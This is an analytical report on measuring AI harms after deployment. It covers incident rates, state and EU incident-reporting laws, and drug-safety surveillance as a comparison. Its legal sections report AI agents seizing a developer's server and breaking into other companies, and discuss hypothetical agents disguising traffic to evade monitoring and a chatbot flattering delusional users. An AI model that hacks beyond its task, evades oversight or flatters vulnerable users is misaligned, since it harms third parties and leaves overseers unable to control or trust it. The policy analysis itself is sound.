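Harm per exposure would have fallen to 71% of its earlier level instead of 56%, and there would have been about 5.1 million harmful conversations. If ChatGPT had 77% of the conversations in 2024, the other chatbots' rate of bad replies would have had to rise from 20% to about 80% to cancel the improvement. The conclusion that replies improved on average is therefore fairly robust to differences between companies, as long as OpenAI's own figures are right.

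Things can still get worse for one group without showing up in the average. Most of the well-known suicide cases involve teenagers. Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots are popular with teenagers, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or platforms like Character.AI separately. OpenAI's figures would be a poor substitute for data from those platforms.

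Annual totals can also hide a decline within the year. If US users grew steadily through 2025, the assumptions above imply roughly 640,000 harmful conversations in July but only about 130,000 in December, even though the total for the year rose. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period. Monthly estimates would show it, but they would depend more on exactly when each new model improved the replies.

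Mengesha and colleagues express their uncertainty with a simulation that gives "mitigating" a weight of 59%, "unclassifiable" 32% and "escalating" 10%. These weights are hard to interpret because the simulation varies harm and exposure independently, although the harm figures were calculated from the exposure figures and share their errors. The simulation also relies on margins of error that the researchers chose by judgement.

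The method works better for self-driving cars, where official crash reports supply the harm count. Reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated distance rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles. The 2025 distance is uncertain because it depends on whether Waymo drives 49% or 68% of the total, and Mengesha and colleagues average the two results. Using only the 49% share gives a rate of about 4.4, and using only the 68% share gives about 7.5, both below the 2024 rate.

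The same method does not work for AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms. Attackers do not report how often they try or whether they used AI, so there is no usable measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as unknown, which is more useful than calculating a precise rate from an invented denominator.

### Coding incidents against legal duties

Researchers have also used incident records to ask whether companies meet their legal duties. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents from 1,365 in the AI Incident Database, excluding scams and most other deliberate misuse. They then used software to search the reports for words that suggested compliance with nine provisions of the EU's AI Act, its data-protection law and a voluntary US framework.

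In 77.1% of incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. They also found almost none of the required data-protection assessments. These figures mainly reflect what news stories mention, and a journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to say whether the software's maker completed an impact assessment. The AI Act also dates from 2024, so a company could not have breached it in 2020, when the sample begins. Mumtaz and colleagues say their coding does not replace a legal judgement, but they still describe many of the incidents as "non-compliant".

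Mumtaz and colleagues found at least partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty in 87.5% of the 24 incidents detected by companies' own monitoring, but in only 5.3% of the 456 incidents found by outsiders. They suggest that internal monitoring may contribute to better compliance. However, the way a company detected an incident was one of their two indicators of compliance, so the gap results at least partly from how they measured compliance and cannot show that monitoring improves it.

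The 24 cases are also a poor guide to how often companies find their own problems, because a fault that a company fixes before anyone complains may never become public. The coding is more informative about visible actions such as recalling, suspending or shutting down a system, which reports mentioned in 57.5% of incidents. Journalists are much more likely to notice these actions than an internal document. To test the monitoring duty, a regulator would have to inspect companies' records, including those of firms that have had no public incident.

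### Posts by users

Social media can reveal problems too small for a newspaper. If a chatbot ignores an instruction and the user loses an hour's work, journalists are unlikely to report it, but the user may post the conversation. In 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, collected user reports of AI misbehaviour. Testers can try to reproduce such examples, and several similar posts about one model may give a provider reason to search its logs.

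Social media posts are harder to use as a measure of how common misbehaviour is. A screenshot may leave out an earlier instruction that explains the answer, and many people may repost the same example. The number of posts also grows with the number of users.

Comparing complaints with all posts about the same chatbot removes part of this effect. If complaints rise from 100 in 10,000 posts to 400 in 40,000, their share is still 1%. This comparison would not correct for a sudden fashion for sharing a particular fault, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery. Such a fashion may also partly explain the rise in Reddit posts about therapy and companionship that Dai and colleagues cite.

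## Incident reports required by law

News-based databases include a harm only if someone outside the company learns of it. Reporting laws instead require the company to tell an authority what it has found. California has had such a law for developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The European Union has one set of reporting rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

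Most AI products fall outside all of these laws. Mengesha and colleagues wrote in May 2026, before Illinois acted, that no jurisdiction besides the EU, California and New York required or even encouraged AI-specific incident reports. This is accurate only if we exclude China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content and illegal use of their services. Those rules mainly cover illegal content and contain little about malfunctions.

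### What the laws require

The three US laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). They share most of their wording.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What the authority must publish or pass on | Maximum penalty |
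|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
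| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Nothing | Set by each member state |
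| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office | Nothing | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China, generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content and illegal use | "Promptly" | The relevant authorities | Nothing | Depends on the law broken |

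The three states define a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its answers), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

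A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

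The deadlines start at different moments. California's SB 53 gives a company 15 days from "discovering" an incident but doesn't define the word, so a company might argue that it discovers an incident only when its investigation ends. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI learned on 5 July 2026 that agents had taken control of one of its servers, six days before they began to break into Hugging Face. If the takeover had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, before the break-in, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after it ended. SB 53 gives officials no power to stop a test, so an early report would have helped only if they had understood it and persuaded OpenAI to act.

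If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This rule would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, because a user's plan for a shooting is not one of the four kinds of critical safety incident.

A report can be very short, because the states' forms need only ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the company was using the model internally. The laws don't require logs, a cause or any measure of exposure, so officials could not calculate a rate of harm from the reports. New York could perhaps ask for more, because its law lets the new office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must also send each state confidential summaries,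 normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries might describe dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, but the developer decides what to assess.

Every developer above the computing threshold has to report incidents, but the fine for failing to report applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company just above that revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

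Sidhu and colleagues explain that the reporting deadline under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The EU's Omnibus law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, so reports under Article 73 will probably be rare before then. The duties for general-purpose models already apply.

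Article 72 of the AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release. The Code of Practice contains similar commitments for general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither prescribes a method of analysis. Two companies could therefore both comply but produce figures that aren't comparable.

### A break-in that injures nobody

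Suppose an AI agent doing a routine task for its developer breaks into another company's servers and copies customer records. The victim spends $3 million on repairs, and nobody is hurt.

In the three US states, the developer would probably not have to report this. The agent took customer records, not model weights, and the rule on loss of control requires death or injury. The definition of catastrophic risk includes autonomous cyberattacks, but the damage would have to exceed $1 billion, more than 300 times the loss in this case. It seems strained to read the definition as covering harm from any autonomous attack, however small, because it is built around the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

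The developer would still have to report the incident as deception if the agent disguised its traffic to get past the developer's monitoring and this behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that risk, and if it decides against reporting, officials may never hear of the case.

The rule would be harder to apply if the agent did this during a test of its hacking skills, as OpenAI's agents were undergoing in July. The rule exempts evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. A hacking test has a different purpose, so the exception arguably doesn't apply, but a company could reply that agents in such a test are encouraged to get around every obstacle they meet.

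If the agent ran on a general-purpose model covered by Article 55, the same break-in would be more likely to require a report in the EU. The Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, even if no one was hurt. Article 73 would apply only if the agent was part of a high-risk system and the theft seriously harmed property or breached a fundamental-rights duty.

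### A chatbot that slightly worsens thousands of delusions

Suppose an update makes a chatbot slightly more likely to agree with its users, 10,000 of whom have delusional beliefs. The update raises the share of them who need hospital treatment within a year from 5% to 6%, so 600 need it instead of 500.

The developer would have nothing to report in California, New York or Illinois, even if the update led to 100 deaths, because the chatbot would not have helped to build a weapon, committed a crime on its own or evaded anyone's control. The developer has not lost control of the model in any ordinary sense either, because the chatbot is running exactly as released.

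The EU's definition comes closer because it includes serious harm to a person's health that an AI system causes indirectly. A hospital stay could qualify if the chatbot's model falls under Article 55. A slight worsening in each of the other users would not qualify, however many there were, because the harm to at least one person must be serious.

The provider would also struggle to say which hospital stays to report. Each of the 600 patients has a one in six chance of being among the extra 100. The EU's rules require a causal link between the system and the harm, or at least a reasonable likelihood of one, and one in six is probably too low. The provider might be fairly sure that the update had sent about 100 people to hospital but be unable to identify any reportable case.

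Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem how to count harm from one model when it is spread across many people. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A better rule for harm spread this way would require a report when a rate changes, such as when the share of replies that confirm a delusion rises by a fixed proportion after an update. Providers could measure this in their logs, but they would have to keep the same definitions from year to year, which OpenAI has said it might not do.

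### California's proposals and its suit against OpenAI

In September 2026, after the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to California's AI law by 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that he asked how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like the recent hackings. The article says SB 53 covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks that have materialised. That summary omits the rule on deception, but it fairly describes how the law would treat most break-ins.

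Newsom released the recommendations of a panel of four experts on 18 November, according to Random Length News. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists the main ones. The panel wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days. State officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

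SB 53 already protects employees who manage catastrophic risks if they warn the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. They don't have to wait for an incident, so they can report a near miss that the company has no duty to report. Extending the protection to contractors would matter if outside firms run some of a developer's tests or review its flagged conversations.

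The recommendations would take effect only if the legislature passed bills, which members can introduce from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, elected to succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

A 48-hour limit would give California the shortest deadline of the three states instead of the longest. But for a break-in without injuries, the wider definition matters more, because SB 53 sets no deadline for events outside its current definition. Very early reports will contain more mistakes, but SB 53 already lets companies amend a report after filing it, which makes a short deadline easier to defend.

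The panel considered only catastrophic risk and did not propose measures against discrimination, job losses or harm to mental health. The law would therefore probably not cover a chatbot that worsens delusions. Some panel members argue that licensed auditors who test models for catastrophic risk will later make it easier to test for other harms. This may be true, but it would be hard to detect a one-point rise in hospital stays by testing a model before release.

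In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. Jefferson Public Radio describes the suit as an attempt to hold the company legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A victory for Bonta could make developers more careful by making them pay for the damage, but it would not by itself require them to report future attacks. The case may still produce evidence, because each side in a civil suit can usually demand documents from the other. Those documents could be far more detailed than the brief description SB 53 requires.

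### Crash reports from automated cars

Compulsory reporting has a much longer record in US road safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, applies to makers and operators of self-driving cars, and of cars whose driver assistance controls both steering and speed while a human watches the road. They must report certain crashes if the system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

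The reporting threshold is far lower than in the state AI laws. At first, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which somebody died or needed hospital treatment. They also had to report minor crashes of self-driving cars monthly. In June 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of self-driving crashes that caused less than $1,000 of property damage and had no serious consequences. NHTSA publishes data on individual crashes, although companies can ask it to withhold some details, including the description of the crash.

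The order does not require companies to report how far their cars drive, so the crash counts can't be converted into crash rates without other data. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the distance before they could conclude that self-driving cars crashed less often per mile in 2025 than in 2024.

The 2025 amendment complicates that comparison because companies no longer had to report some minor crashes in the second half of the year. At the 2024 rate, the distance driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 reported crashes, but companies reported 1,021. To explain the whole decline, the new threshold would have had to exclude about 740 crashes in half a year. That seems too many, so part of the decline is probably real, though how much is uncertain. NHTSA could reduce the uncertainty by publishing counts for both years under the newer, narrower definition.

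Low reporting thresholds don't guarantee complete reports. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car operated by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate criminal case, it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine.

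Cruise's report left out the dragging, but it would have met a rule that required companies only to report a crash. Investigators found the omission because the car had recorded the dragging and they could compare the recording with what Cruise had told them. Under SB 53, the developer submits a short statement and doesn't have to hand over the records behind it. An official who read "an agent gained unauthorised access to a server" would be unlikely to notice that a detail as important as the dragging was missing.

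### Where to set the threshold

When Newsom signed SB 53, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, objected that the law would make developers spend time and money on "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*. The objection has some force against the sections on safety plans and risk assessments, but it is a weak argument against incident reports, which concern events that have already happened. If the aim is to address demonstrable harms, California should require more incident reports, including reports of ordinary injuries that SB 53 leaves out.

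The number of reports is a more serious difficulty. Companies already receive many automatic alerts, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that sorting them takes a lot of staff time. If a developer had to report every refused attack or blocked tool call, officials might overlook a dangerous case among thousands of trivial ones. With a more sensible threshold, the staffing looks manageable. If California received 2,000 reports a year and each took three hours to read and follow up, the work would occupy about four people full-time.

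A high threshold saves that work but makes reports too rare to learn from. Suppose agents commit 30 unauthorised break-ins a year, and one in 300 injures somebody. A rule that covers only injuries would produce an average of one report per decade, with a 37% chance of none in a given decade. A rule that covers every break-in would produce about 300 per decade. Officials could use these to learn, before anyone gets hurt, which safeguards tend to fail.

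Other dangerous industries collect reports of near misses for this reason, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. But near misses are harder to define than injuries. An agent that reaches a forbidden server and stops there is an obvious candidate, but it is less clear whether one that only writes about doing so should count. A workable rule could list a few observable events, such as unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, use of stolen credentials or interference with monitoring logs.

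Setting different deadlines for different harms would make it easier to cover more incidents while limiting the work of reporting them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice already vary their deadlines with severity. NHTSA goes further by accepting monthly reports of less serious crashes. Developers could likewise report a dangerous break-in within two days and send a monthly list of contained near misses. The list would take little extra work, because a competent security team would keep one anyway.

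Any threshold will need to change as the technology does. Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that lawmakers start from the purpose of a rule and be ready to replace a measure that no longer serves it. SB 53 only partly follows this advice. It requires California's Department of Technology to review every year which models and developers the law should cover, but not how the law defines a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the agencies that receive the reports must also recommend any updates they consider necessary to the law as a whole.

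A lower threshold would still not reveal incidents that companies fail to notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This is a good reason to accept reports from the public, as all three states do, but officials have to review only the reports from developers.

### Who may read the reports

All three states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The California Legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. A company that has found an unfixed security flaw has good reason to describe it only to people who will not exploit it. Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, because they need not fear that a frank report will end up in the news.

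Other companies cannot learn from mistakes described in reports that are kept confidential. In California, officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor and federal agencies, but must strongly consider trade secrets and security when they do so. Even these readers may receive redacted reports (CalMatters, 2025). A researcher who suspects that the same fault has occurred at three companies would have no way to check.

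The EU's reporting system also makes patterns hard to see. National authorities receive the reports on high-risk systems, while the AI Office receives those on general-purpose models. Mengesha and colleagues say nobody has a mandate to combine these reports or share them with the public. If one model caused similar harm in a German hospital and a Spanish school, two authorities might each treat it as an isolated case.

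The yearly summaries in the US states will be anonymous and will leave out trade secrets. Only a handful of companies train models of this size, so a detailed summary could reveal which of them had reported an incident. Officials may therefore publish little more than the number of incidents. They could instead wait until the company has fixed the fault, then publish the cause, the safeguard that failed and the remedy. Secrecy would then matter much less for security, although disclosure might still embarrass the company.

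From 2028, Illinois will have another way to check what companies report, because it will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, including the part on identifying and responding to critical incidents. An auditor with access to internal records might find an incident that the company had not reported. But auditors depend on the companies for work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that they are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers, and the governor's panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

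California's first summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether companies failed to report any or the break-ins of 2026 fell below the reporting threshold.

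## How drug-safety surveillance works

Drug regulators have collected reports of harm since the 1960s. Their work is called pharmacovigilance, the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines after they reach the market. It starts mainly with spontaneous reports, in which patients, clinicians or companies describe suspected harm without being asked. Researchers then use health records and further studies to test what the reports suggest.

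### What trials miss, and what thalidomide changed

A trial of a few thousand patients can show that a drug works but cannot rule out a rare harm. If no one in a trial of 3,000 people develops liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three, which would mean 5,000 cases among five million later users. Trials also tend to exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. Some harms appear long after an ordinary trial would have ended. Diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone once prescribed to prevent miscarriage, caused a rare vaginal cancer in some daughters of the women who took it. Doctors discovered the link in 1971, when the daughters were in their teens and early twenties.

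Published trials may not report all the harms that occurred. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites an assessment of six leading medical journals in which 27% of trial articles gave no information on severe adverse events.

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many women took it during pregnancy. About 10,000 babies worldwide had severe malformations, often shortened or missing limbs. A doctor in Germany and another in Australia each suspected the drug in 1961, because such malformations were normally so rare that a few cases stood out. No international system existed to combine their observations. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), says the disaster exposed severe deficiencies in drug safety worldwide. Britain started its Yellow Card reporting scheme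 in 1964, and in 1968 the World Health Organization set up a programme for countries to share individual case reports.

### One report, from phone call to assessment

In a hypothetical case, a pharmacist phones the maker of a new antifungal drug about a 54-year-old woman whose skin and eyes turned yellow three weeks after she started taking it. The European Medicines Agency publishes the international standard for handling such calls, the *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025). It requires a valid case to have an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an adverse event.

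"Identifiable" means the information is enough to indicate a real, specific person, so the woman's age or sex is sufficient. The reporter can ask to remain anonymous. A statement that "twenty patients" had jaundice is not a case until the company can link the event to a particular patient, and a social media username alone does not establish that a real person exists. These rules make it easier to spot duplicates and go back for missing details.

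The company keeps the pharmacist's own words and adds a code, perhaps the one for "jaundice", from MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary. Software needs these shared codes to count similar cases together, but a second pharmacist might describe the same illness as hepatitis, which has a different code. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) therefore suggests treating two terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient might not be able to tell which one to use without a specialist's evaluation.

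How fast the company must act also depends on whether the event is serious and whether it is unexpected. An event is serious if it causes death, puts the patient's life at risk at the time, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, causes lasting disability or a birth defect, or is comparably important medically. Developing a dependency can qualify as medically important. An event is unexpected if the drug's official product information does not list it, or lists only a milder or less specific form. If the company is unsure, it must treat the event as unexpected.

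The company must send the regulator an expedited report of any serious and unexpected case within 15 calendar days. The 15 days start when anyone working for the company, including a contractor, has the four elements. If a contractor's call centre takes the pharmacist's call on 3 March, the report is due on 18 March, even if the contractor waits a week to tell the company.

The company cannot withhold the jaundice report on the grounds that it doubts the drug was the cause. EMA's standard treats every spontaneous report as implying a suspicion, even when the reporter offers no opinion on the cause. For cases from a study or a patient support programme, where the company was already collecting information, somebody must first judge that a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility.

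### Did the drug cause it?

Ball and Dal Pan (2022), of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* that causality assessment still relies mainly on expert judgement. An assessor considers the timing and looks for other explanations. In the jaundice case, these would include viral hepatitis, gallstones, alcohol and other medicines.

If the woman's jaundice faded after she stopped taking the drug (dechallenge), the drug becomes a more likely cause, although many illnesses clear up without any change in treatment. If the jaundice came back when she took the drug again (rechallenge), the evidence is much stronger. Doctors rarely repeat a dangerous exposure on purpose, so most rechallenges in serious cases are accidental, for instance when another doctor prescribes the same drug. Neither test helps with a death or a birth defect, which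 stopping the drug cannot reverse.

Some assessors use a checklist that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981. A case scores 2 points if the event followed the drug, 1 if the patient improved after stopping, 2 if the event returned on rechallenge, 2 if no other cause could explain it and 1 for objective confirmation, such as a blood test. Without a rechallenge, the woman could score 6, which counts as "probable" (5 to 8 points). If she had gallstones that could explain the jaundice, she would lose a point instead of gaining two, and her score would fall to 3, or "possible". The checklist makes assessors' reasoning easier to compare, but the score still depends on how thoroughly someone looked for other causes, such as gallstones.

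Many reports lack the details needed for such an assessment. Ball and Dal Pan write that the FDA receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. Eglovitch (2024) reports in *Official* that the agency uses software to find duplicates and sort reports by the quality of their information.

### Finding a pattern among the reports

No regulator can study two million reports one by one, so regulators use software to find drugs whose reports mention a particular event unusually often, a method called disproportionality analysis. In the table below, 30 of the 1,000 reports for drug X mention jaundice, compared with 500 of the 100,000 reports for all other drugs.

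| | Jaundice | Other events only | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 30 | *b* = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 500 | *d* = 99,500 | 100,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 3% / 0.5% = 6.

Evans, Waller and Davis developed the method on Yellow Card data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They called a result a signal if it had at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. Drug X easily passes, with a chi-squared of about 118.

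They applied these criteria to 15 new drugs that had attracted many reports and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further evaluation. The large share of known reactions suggests that the method detects real harms, but it also means that most of what screening finds is already known to doctors. The signals that needed evaluation numbered about 82, or five or six per drug, which is few enough for a regulator to investigate.

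A PRR of 6 means that jaundice makes up six times as large a share of drug X's reports as of other drugs' reports. It does not mean that the drug multiplies the risk of jaundice by six, or that 3% of users develop it. If doctors prescribe drug X to people with liver disease, the disease could account for the whole excess. Cutroneo warns in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* that several published studies have misused such ratios to claim causation, calculate how common a reaction is or rank drugs by risk. The ratios still carry some information about risk. EMA cites research that found they correlate with relative risks from separate epidemiological studies.

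The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to jaundice. If a news story brings in 2,000 reports of nausea from drug X, the 30 jaundice cases become 1% of its reports and the PRR falls to 2. Reports about other drugs can also hide a signal. If one older drug, with 5,000 total reports, accounted for 400 of the 500 jaundice cases in the comparison group, leaving it out would raise drug X's PRR from 6 to 28.5.

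### Small counts and Bayesian shrinkage

Ratios based on few reports are unreliable. If drug Y has 20 reports and one of them lists jaundice, jaundice makes up 5% of its reports and its PRR is about 10, higher than drug X's. A single coincidence could produce this result, and a database with thousands of drugs and event terms will contain many coincidences. The FDA notes that the PRR does not adjust for small counts or for the number of comparisons.

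Bayesian shrinkage addresses the problem by starting from the assumption that a drug is probably unremarkable and letting the data gradually outweigh it. A simple version compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and adds 0.5 to both:

shrunken ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5).

The expected number is the drug's total reports multiplied by the event's share of all reports in the database. For drug X, this is 1,000 × 530 / 101,000, or about 5.2.

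| | Observed | Expected | Ratio before shrinkage | Ratio after shrinkage | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 30 | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Drug Y | 1 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 0.2 |

Shrinkage hardly changes drug X's ratio but cuts drug Y's by about three quarters. The lower limits come from an approximation in *Cardiovascular toxicity profiles of immune checkpoint inhibitors with or without angiogenesis inhibitors*, which uses the same formula. Analysts commonly require the lower limit to exceed 1, so only drug X would produce a signal.

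The FDA's method, the Multi-Item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, uses the whole database to set how strongly it shrinks ratios. In a simplified version, the true ratios of all drug–event pairs follow a gamma distribution with parameters *α* and *β*, and the best estimate of one pair's ratio is (observed + *α*) / (expected + *β*). If most ratios in the database are close to 1, *α* and *β* are large and a few surprising reports change the estimate very little. The disadvantage is delay, because the first few reports of a new harm look like coincidences. EMA says the choice of thresholds affects performance more than the choice of statistic. Low thresholds produce more false signals than staff can investigate, and high ones can delay or prevent the discovery of a reaction.

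### Missing, repeated and prompted reports

Most adverse reactions never reach a regulator. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many were in the official reporting system. The median share missing was 94%, and it was still 85% in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

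Multiplying the number of reports by a fixed factor does not reliably correct for under-reporting, because estimates of the share of cases that go unreported vary too much. The middle half of them ran from 82% to 98%. With 60 reports, the true number of cases would be about 330 at the lower figure, 1,000 at the median and 3,000 at the higher one. Reporting of severe skin reactions also varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening loss of skin, were reported to the national programme. At one Australian hospital, 72% of patients with severe skin reactions to drugs had their reactions reported.

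Publicity can sharply increase the number of reports. In New Zealand, the thyroid tablet Eltroxin had drawn only 14 reports in about 30 years of use. In 2007 its maker changed the tablet's appearance and inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient. After complaints received heavy media coverage, more than 1,400 reports arrived within 18 months. Some patients may have needed a different dose after the switch, but the hundredfold rise in reports is much stronger evidence of public alarm than of an equal rise in harm. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists regulatory action and lawsuits as other influences on reporting. Companies must forward cases they learn of through litigation, so a large lawsuit can add thousands of reports about events that happened years earlier.

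Duplicates inflate the counts further. If the woman with jaundice, her doctor and her pharmacist each report her illness, and nobody notices that the reports describe the same patient, her case is counted three times, which is enough to meet the minimum count that Evans and colleagues used.

Finally, the reports do not show how many people took the drug, so they lack a denominator for calculating rates. Sales figures give a rough one, but the share of cases that people report remains unknown.

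### Testing a signal in health records

Active surveillance is a planned search for harms in data on a defined population. Health records and insurance claims also cover people who took the drug without any problem, so they show how many people took it, which spontaneous reports do not. The FDA's main active surveillance system is Sentinel, which grew out of a 2007 law. Insurers and health systems keep their records in a common format on their own computers. The FDA sends them a program that defines the drug, the harm and the comparison group. Each organisation runs the program and returns mainly summary results, so the FDA does not need to hold everyone's medical history.

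Congress passed the law after the failure to act sooner on rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. Spontaneous reports were poorly suited to detecting its main danger, heart attacks. Many users were older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one have a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Among a million users, a drug that doubles a yearly risk of 1 in 100 causes 10,000 extra cases a year, while a drug that causes a striking condition in 1 user in 100,000 causes only ten, but doctors are much more likely to report those ten.

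A warning had come from a trial in 2000, in which 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or rofecoxib had raised it.

David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the risk using the records of about 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. They identified 8,143 cases of serious heart disease and matched each patient with up to four members of the same age and sex who had not had such an event. They compared which painkillers the two groups took. The odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher with rofecoxib than with celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of rofecoxib, the odds were more than three times as high as in people who had stopped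 taking such painkillers, though this figure came from few patients and was imprecise.

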